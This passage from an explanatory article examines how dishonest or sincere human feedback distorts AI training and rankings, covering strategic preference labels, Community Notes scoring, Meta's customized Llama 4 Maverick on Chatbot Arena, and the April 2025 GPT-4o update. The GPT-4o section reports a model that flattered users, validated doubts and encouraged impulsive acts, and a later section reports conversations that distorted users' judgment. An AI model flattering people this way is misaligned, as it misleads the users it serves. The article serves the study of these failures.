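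The reward need not be money. Shnayder and colleagues mention that Google gave a terabyte of online storage to people who had written 200 contributions about local places, though this rewarded quantity rather than quality. The news site Slashdot gave moderators "karma" points for rating comments, and Miller and colleagues report that the staff noticed some ratings coming in faster than anyone could have read the comments. A voting site could avoid rewarding quantity by tying free use of expensive models to a peer-prediction score.

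Such a scheme would need accounts that last long enough to collect the credits, so voters would lose some anonymity. It would also attract people who came for the credits and who, like paid annotators, would have reason to look for an easier rule than reading. Most importantly, the credits wouldn't influence someone voting to promote a model, who could do without them. The site could instead limit how far any such voter can move the result, which doesn't require knowing what they want.

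## Limiting what a dishonest rater can change: robust training and Community Notes

Suppose ten people rate a response on a scale from 1 to 10. Nine give it a 4. The tenth also thinks it deserves a 4, but reports a 10 to promote it. The mean rises from 4 to 4.6, while the median stays at 4. A developer who uses the median can therefore keep the lie from changing the result without knowing who lied or whether anyone did. Four of the ten could report a 10 and the median would still be 4, but a fifth would raise it to 7. Honest ratings are usually more spread out, so one lie can shift the median, but only by about one place in the sorted list of ratings.

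Preference labels are harder to protect in this way because each one records only a choice between two responses. The usual method of combining them also gives people a reason to lie about some of their choices.

### Lying about a third response

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the Bradley–Terry model does when annotators differ in ways it can't see, such as income or taste. They proved that it then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

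Borda count of A = average share of people who prefer A, taken over all the responses it could face

If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the best-fitting scores are those that predict each response's actual number of wins. A response with more wins therefore gets a higher score, whichever responses it beat. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sore back. Response A suggests exercises, B recommends a brand of heat patch, and C gives vague advice about staying healthy. Ten annotators compare all three pairs. Six like A best, then B, then C, and the other four like B best, then A, then C. If three of those four claim to prefer C to A, the number of comparisons each response wins changes as follows.

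| Response | Wins with honest labels | Wins after three lies |
|---|---|---|
| A (exercises) | 16 | 13 |
| B (heat patch) | 14 | 14 |
| C (vague advice) | 0 | 3 |

B now ranks first, although only three of the 30 labels are false and none involves B. A still beats B six to four in their direct comparison. An auditor who suspected the maker of the heat patch and checked only B's comparisons would find nothing wrong. With 100 annotators split 52 to 48, five false labels out of 300 would be enough to put B first.

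Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward this kind of lie. The lie can also backfire. If the annotators were split five to five and both camps lied about C, all three responses would tie at ten wins, even though everybody liked C least. Paid annotators, unlike anonymous visitors, would also risk being caught, because a pair with such a clear answer is the kind a company would use as a planted question.

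### Caring more than a label can show

People may also lie because a preference label can't record how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. Suppose these users make up 80% and each loses one point of value from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains ten. Including it would add 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of users would choose the answer without it.

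Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when there are different types of user, nobody can reliably recover the ranking by average value from anonymous labels, however many labels are collected. They also found that linking just two labels to the same person allows a partial correction, so anonymity makes it harder to serve honest users as well as to catch dishonest ones.

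In one example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. On average, people value long and short summaries at 1.33 and medium ones at 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths, so direct preference optimisation ranks them first. The example assumes that people sometimes choose the summary they like less. Those who strongly prefer long summaries pick them over medium ones 95% of the time and over short ones 98% of the time. If this group always picked long summaries, long summaries would rank first.

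It is hard to call that lying, since each of these labels would name the response the person prefers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by defining honesty in terms of how often someone would choose each response. According to the paper, judging single labels instead would have blurred the line between manipulating a result and correcting one's own mistakes.

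Annotators who already choose their preferred response nearly every time have little room to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that with such annotators, RLHF approaches a rule that settles each issue by a separate vote and gives nobody a reason to lie. But the annotators in the sore-back example were perfectly decisive, and lying still helped because a label about A and C affected whether A ranked above B. The result therefore seems to remove the incentive to lie only where the issues can be kept separate.

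A change in the ranking doesn't prove that anyone lied, either. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two responses swap places when a third response makes up 4% of those sampled for comparison instead of 2%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### The price of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if the following holds for every annotator, every possible misreport and anything the other annotators might do:

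expected value to the annotator of being honest ≥ expected value to the annotator of misreporting

"Value" here means how much the annotator likes what the trained model does, so the definition covers people who want to change the model rather than earn a bonus. The paper shows that two existing methods for training on varied preferences fail the test.

Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, A is worth 0.5 to each annotator, for a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 in total, so a model trained for the highest total learns to give A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them. Its total drops to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the model learns to give B instead. The first annotator then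 gets a response worth 0.75 to them instead of 0.5, while the value to the second falls from 0.5 to 0.

The paper also proves that one dishonest annotator can make a model almost worthless to the group. In the proof's extreme example, all the other annotators want the same thing, but so mildly that their combined preference only equals the strongest preference the method will accept from one person. The dishonest annotator claims to feel that strongly about something nobody cares about, because it comes with a tiny benefit that only that annotator wants. If the others felt twice as strongly, the lie would fail. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how bad the damage usually is.

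Strategyproofness has a price, which the paper also calculates. If 1 is the value of getting one's favorite outcome and there are k annotators, any strategyproof method must in the worst case fall short of the best possible average value by at least

(k − 1) / k

In the worst case, a model trained with k annotators therefore achieves at most 1/k of what was possible, or a tenth with ten annotators and a thousandth with a thousand. The paper's abstract omits "worst case", so the result sounds like a prediction for every dataset.

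The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. When a vote could have three or more outcomes, the only rules that never reward lying are those that always follow one particular voter. A rule could also choose by lottery among such dictatorships and votes between two fixed outcomes. Suppose the method always follows Ruth, and her favorite response is worthless to the other nine annotators. Her second choice is almost as good for her and is everyone else's favorite. The model gives Ruth her favorite, which has an average value of 0.1, when her second choice would have averaged nearly 1.

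### Training on the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding the assumption that the model can change each quality of its responses without affecting the others. Their method first uses each annotator's labels to estimate how much that person values each quality. It then takes the median estimate for each quality across annotators. Since the estimates are uncertain, it considers all the medians consistent with the labels and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favorable one.

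Suppose seven of ten annotators like warmth and three dislike it. The median is positive, so the model learns to be warm. If one of the three pretends to hate warmth, the median stays the same because their value was already below it. Pretending to like warmth could only help the seven who do. Exaggeration worked for the annotator who wanted detail because the method added up everyone's values, and because the model had to choose between a more detailed response and a warmer one. Real chatbots face such conflicts too, since a response can't be both brief and exhaustive.

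With a limited number of labels, the estimates contain errors, so an annotator can still gain something by lying. The paper's limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator, so going from 100 labels to 400 halves it. The limit on lost quality includes a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators. To keep that term constant, a company that doubles its annotators must collect four times as many labels from each. Most Chatbot Arena users cast too few votes for anyone to estimate their individual values.

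The paper also claims that the trained model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and labels grow. But its proof assumes that the median of a large group is close to the mean, which is false when opinions are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the mean value of the information is 1.2 but the median is −1. A model trained on the median would leave the information out, and adding annotators would make this more certain. The median stops people from gaining by exaggeration because it ignores strength of feeling, so it also ignores strong feelings that are real.

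Another approach adjusts the weight of each worker's feedback over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for weights that give honest workers more long-term influence or payment than they could get by misreporting. This requires workers who stay long enough to care about their future influence, and a platform that can recognize them.

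### When the training labels follow two standards

Some researchers set motives aside and, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues, look for training methods that still work when someone has altered a certain fraction of the labels. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives some idea of how a second standard can affect a reward model, although nobody in it was trying to cause harm.

The researchers used preference data from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both halves, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

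| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matched annotators' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Someone who wanted a harmless model would see the helpfulness labels as damaging, even if every annotator had followed the instructions. The experiment can't show how few such labels would be enough to matter, because each kind made up half of the data.

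The researchers also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response rather than one score. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than from something missing from the data. For one version, this share was 89% with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both. A developer could therefore notice that a dataset mixes two standards without knowing who gave which label. The measure doesn't show whether the second standard comes from a hostile group or from people with different instructions.

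A developer who finds such a mixture can train the chatbot cautiously by using a score near the bottom of each range. With this method, the reward model preferred the harmful response on 20.3% of jailbreaks, down from 30.5%, in one version and on 13.4%, down from 32.1%, in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points in the first version and stayed the same in the second. However, a low score from a few people can outweigh approval from everyone else. That is useful when the few have noticed a danger, but it presumably also helps anyone who wants to keep good responses out.

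### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, has to limit dishonest influence at a much larger scale. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since launched similar programs. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors, under pseudonyms, rate whether the notes are helpful. The ratings can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and many raters have political reasons to favor one note over another.

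Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the model behind the scores:

rating = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_i × δ_j + error

Here μ is the average rating and α_i is how generous rater i tends to be. The quality of note j is β_j, and a note needs a high β_j to appear on the site. γ_i and δ_j represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software infers both from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If γ_i and δ_j have the same sign, the model predicts a higher rating for reasons unrelated to quality.

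Suppose a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. All 90 raters at +1 find a note helpful, and all ten at −1 find it unhelpful. The model can fit every rating by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a quality of 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If 70% of each group finds a second note helpful, that note gets a viewpoint of 0 and a quality of 0.2. The second note therefore scores higher, although 90% of all raters found the first note helpful and only 70% found the second helpful.

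Separating quality from viewpoint requires ratings from both sides. If only the plus side had rated the first note, the software would attribute the ratings about equally to quality and viewpoint, because it penalizes large values of both. The note's quality would then be 0.25.

The same idea would have helped with Inge's honest votes for short responses, which the Dawid–Skene model treated as errors. If the viewpoint scale ran from preferring short responses to preferring long ones, Inge would be at one end and Ruth and Omar at the other. A response would then need approval from both ends to score well.

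To do this, the software needs many ratings from each person and many people rating the same thing. The dataset in the paper has 45 million ratings, averaging 109 per rater and 123 per note, after the researchers removed raters and notes with few ratings. Chatbot Arena's votes are too sparse for this. Community Notes treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes. Goyal and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability because approval from neutral raters counts as evidence of quality.

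### Giving careful raters more weight

After allowing for viewpoint, this model gives every rater the same influence on quality, even someone who flips a coin. Goyal and colleagues propose replacing β_j with ρ_i × β_j, where ρ_i measures how closely rater i's ratings follow the quality of the notes. They estimate it as

ρ_i = (Σ_j d_ij × β_j + λ) / (Σ_j β_j² + λ)

and set it to zero if the result is negative. Here d_ij is what remains of a rating after subtracting the average, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. If these remainders match the notes' estimated quality, ρ_i is 1. For someone who has rated many notes at random, it is close to zero. The constant λ keeps new raters near 1, so they have normal influence until their ratings suggest otherwise. As in peer prediction, a rater does well by fitting what others report, but the reward is influence rather than money.

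The weights seem to measure something real. The researchers randomly split each rater's history in half and calculated a simpler version of the weight for each half. The two correlated at 0.89 among raters with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50.

A rater who is mostly honest would lose little influence. Suppose someone behaves like the annotator who worked for the drinks company, following quality on nine notes out of ten and giving the opposite rating on the tenth. If the notes are equally far from average quality, that rater's weight is about 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. About a tenth of the real raters in the dataset have a lower weight. The paper acknowledges that someone could build a good reputation by rating honestly and then use it against a few notes.

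Starting new raters at zero would make manipulation harder, but it would slow the scoring of new notes and discount honest newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's model of cheap pseudonyms.

### Testing a scoring rule without an answer key

Nobody can check these scores against the true quality of the notes, so Goyal and colleagues set out four requirements for a good scoring rule. It should produce scores that settle after few ratings and that dishonest raters cannot move far. It should also identify which raters are informative, and its scores should approach the true quality as ratings accumulate. The last requirement excludes useless rules such as giving every note the same score, which would settle immediately and resist all manipulation.

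To test how quickly scores settle, the researchers compared early scores with later ones for the same notes. With the new weights, the model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as the current model. But they point out that a model that quickly reached the wrong answer would also do well, because each model was compared with its own later scores.

The next test replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 real raters so that a third voted by viewpoint alone, a third voted at random, and a third called everything helpful. In about 96% of cases, a randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen altered one. This is a good result against carelessness and blind partisanship, but the test did not include altered raters who behaved honestly most of the time.

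A harder test simulated groups of raters from one camp who all gave low ratings to good notes from the other. The raters already had long histories, which gave them established weights. The next table shows how far the scores of the targeted notes typically moved, in standard deviations. (The paper reports squared distances, and these are their square roots.)

| Dishonest raters | Share of all raters | Added ratings, as a share of all ratings | Shift with the current model | Shift with the new weights |
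|---|---|---|---|---|
| 996 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 1,984 | 0.48% | 0.09% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 3,938 | 0.95% | 0.36% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 7,756 | 1.88% | 1.42% | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Goyal and colleagues report that the weights reduce the damage by 8% to 39%, but those figures are for squared distances. The distances themselves shrink by only 4% to 22%. In the first row, only one rating in 4,500 was dishonest, but these ratings moved 965 notes by about 0.3 standard deviations because they were concentrated on those notes, with about ten on each. The share of dishonest labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the harm done to any one item. Goyal and colleagues don't report how many of the notes would have disappeared from the site.

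These simulated raters followed a fixed plan, while real ones could adapt to the scoring rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a similar weakness in auctions designed by machine learning. Developers test these auctions by using software to search for lies that would benefit a bidder, and if the search is weak, the auction looks safer than it is.

For the fourth requirement, the researchers invented notes with known quality and simulated the ratings. When 30% of raters ignored quality entirely, the new weights reduced the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.143. With no bad raters, it fell from 0.107 to 0.101. The simulated raters behaved much as the new method's formula assumes, which favors that method, so these tests show only that the software can recover quality if people rate notes in this way.

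### What agreement across camps leaves out

A rule that rewards agreement can hold back a correct note that one camp dislikes. Suppose 95% of the plus side and 20% of the minus side approve of an accurate but unwelcome note. With the same simplified numbers as before, it scores 0.075 for quality, while a bland note that 65% of each camp approves of scores 0.15. The first note's score would be the same whether the minus side was right or wrong about it.

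Experts can also lose influence when they are right. If a specialist spots a flaw that most raters miss, Goyal and colleagues expect the specialist's weight to be high once later ratings confirm the judgment. Until then, disagreeing with the others lowers that weight, and it stays lower if they never notice the flaw. The viewpoint scale doesn't account for this kind of disagreement because its only dimension mostly captures politics. For chatbot responses, developers would also have to decide which disagreements count as viewpoint. People differ about length, tone, religion and much else, and a single scale would treat most of those differences as noise.

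The rule also gives a small camp a lot of power. Suppose 90 raters on the plus side and ten on the minus side all find a note helpful, so its quality is 0.5. If five of the ten dishonestly call it unhelpful, its quality drops to 0.25. The plain average would fall only from 1 to 0.95, and the median wouldn't change. Someone with accounts in both camps could also fake the agreement that gives a bad note a high score.

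The median withstands more manipulation, but it fails completely once one party has a majority. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee limits what one annotator can gain by lying, but it treats each account as a separate annotator. On a site open to Sybil attacks, one person with 11 accounts can outvote ten honest people.

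## Sincere feedback that misled: Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o in 2025

Limiting how much a dishonest voter can change doesn't prevent honest votes from misleading. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's ranking misled people about a new Meta model, and user ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter its users. As far as anyone knows, nobody voted dishonestly in either case.

### The Maverick that came second

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", according to a copy of the announcement on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users took this to be the released model's rank. When they tried that model, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on Chatbot Arena.

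The site's operators then added the released version to the battles. By April 12 it ranked 32nd, though the score differences between models are often marginal, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Meta had not completely hidden the difference, since it had entered the model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized models. But the site's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clear that it had customized the model to appeal to human preferences. They also announced that they were updating their policies.

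Meta's head of generative AI blamed the mixed reports about the released models on services that were still setting them up, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this happen.

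The votes could all have been accurate. People compared the experimental model with others and often preferred it. The mistake was applying their votes to a different model, which no check on the voters could have revealed.

### Readers against voters

The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, responses and votes. The Decoder found that the model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. The newsletter thezvi quotes one reader who called the winning responses "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and another who struggled to find one that didn't begin by praising the question. Many people would agree, but the voters had seen the same responses and chosen them. These readers had only their own preferences to offer against those votes.

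Some votes do contain checkable mistakes. Surge AI, which sells annotation and so has a commercial interest in criticizing free votes, reread 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

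Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret. If every vote named a winner, coin flips would disagree with about half of them, so Surge AI's readers agreed with voters slightly less often than chance. The experts who reviewed votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed with voters far more often. Surge AI may have looked at an unusual set of votes or judged them by a different standard, and the percentage doesn't show whose standard was better.

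The operators had been trying to measure the influence of style since 2024, when Arena reported that the ranking changed noticeably after a correction for length and formatting. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w × (style_A − style_B)))

where "style" might be the length of a response and w is the weight that best fits the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but A's responses are one unit longer and w is 0.24. A will win 56% of the time. The ordinary formula would put A's score 0.24 higher, while the extended one attributes the whole advantage to length.

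*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the correction to emojis and tone, using a language model to rate each response's tone from very negative to very positive. Length had the largest weight, 0.24. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The weight for emojis was slightly below zero, which casts doubt on Surge AI's claim that emojis raise a model's rank. They may only seem to help because they are common in long, cheerful responses.

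The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth after the correction for length and formatting. That is still far above the released version's 32nd place, which suggests that these features explain only part of the gap. Chen, Chiang and colleagues also warn that cheerful responses may be better in other ways, so some of the apparent effect of tone could be due to quality.

It is also debatable whether a ranking should remove the effect of length. The student revising for an exam had good reason to prefer the longer plant-biology response, because the extra text explained the answer. Correcting for length would remove some of the credit for that explanation as well as credit for padding.

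A preference for confident wording is harder to defend as a matter of taste. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Tom Hosking and colleagues, reported that assertive wording can hide factual errors from annotators. Someone who wants a correct answer may therefore sincerely vote for a wrong one because it sounds confident.

### The best of 27 scores

Meta had also used the site to choose among its models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. The paper's conference abstract says one provider tried 27 variants before making a single model public in second place. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

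A company that tests several variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one that is too high. Suppose it enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each copy is equally likely to score 1,190 or 1,210. With two copies, the better score is 1,210 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 1,205. With five copies, the best score averages 1,209, even though the model is no better and every voter may have been honest.

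Actual errors follow something closer to a bell curve, for which

expected best score = true score + m × standard error

The multiplier m is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The standard error is roughly 11 points when each copy has 1,000 votes and 6.3 points when each has 3,000.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
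|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

On the site's scale, a model rated 22 points above another should win about 53% of their battles. Few users would notice the difference, but it can move a model several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

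LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that those two scores have overlapping margins of error and differ only by ordinary noise. This is right, since the 17-point gap is close to its standard error of about 15. But a company that can discard the lower score can use that noise to raise its published score.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in their summary of a simulation that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the width chosen for the curve determined the result. By the formula above, a 100-point gain from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a 50-point gain from 20 requires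 about 27. Both standard deviations are much larger than the noise in the Aya scores.

The operators ran their own simulation and found an inflation of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. They added that the inflation fades as new votes arrive, though this may take a while. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high and the next 2,000 are accurate, a score that pools them all will still be nearly seven points too high. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the operators promised to mark its model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

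Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score selects for both quality and luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and chance adds an error of 11. The best score will be about 46 points above the average variant's true score. About 11 of those points come from luck and will disappear with fresh votes, while the other 35 reflect a real advantage. The operators argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

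However, "best" here means most popular with the site's voters. If a variant is popular because it praises people's questions, fresh votes from the same public will confirm its advantage. A developer that enters 27 variants is also more likely to find such a variant than a developer that enters only one. The operators say that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, under a policy they published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs during their study and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

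Testing more variants also gives a company more of the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. To see how useful such data could be, they trained three versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU, a broader test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The operators object that a language model judged the ArenaHard responses, so the experiment doesn't show how voters would have reacted. It still suggests that a company can make its model better at the kind of question asked on the site without improving it much in general.

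An outsider who has only the published model's votes can't correct for selection, because the correction depends on how many other variants the company tried. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many private variants each company can test at once, for example to three. The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed because this didn't address companies' freedom to pick the highest-scoring variant and leave the other results unpublished.

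### A thumbs-up for flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Unlike a preference label, each rating concerns a single response, so a user who likes a flattering answer may never see a franker one. OpenAI combines several reward signals during training, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

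Suppose someone asks for feedback on a weak business plan. In this invented example, the main reward signal scores a frank response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank response scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. If it makes up 30%, the flattering response scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though no user had changed a rating.

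OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model because it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

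The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful.

OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that its behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing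 more influence and to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Later research makes its explanation more plausible. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.

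Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern among users of Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's view of reality or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the main study's 1.5 million conversations. On invented prompts, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes scored the riskier ones higher.

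These ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to a chatbot. But they found users who sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up can record someone's sincere approval when they first read a message, but not the regret they may feel after sending it, and collecting more ratings would not reveal that regret.

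### Feedback that would pass an audit

An auditor looking for dishonest or careless people would probably have approved the feedback in both cases. People who enjoy praise would tend to give the same answer if asked again, and they could get planted questions right by noticing obvious errors. Tests for abnormal voters would flag few of them if most people shared their taste. Peer prediction might even reward them, because a shared liking for cheerful responses produces agreement.

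Evidence from outside the original feedback exposed both problems. The operators could identify the model Meta had submitted, and because Meta had released a different one, they could enter the released model in the same battles and compare the results. OpenAI could see how GPT-4o behaved once many more people were using it.

OpenAI still had to decide that this behavior was a fault, since many users had liked it. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, which gave OpenAI a more definite basis for that decision than its testers' unease. Users had not agreed to this rule by rating responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some might have preferred a different one, but OpenAI could have tested the model against it before the launch.
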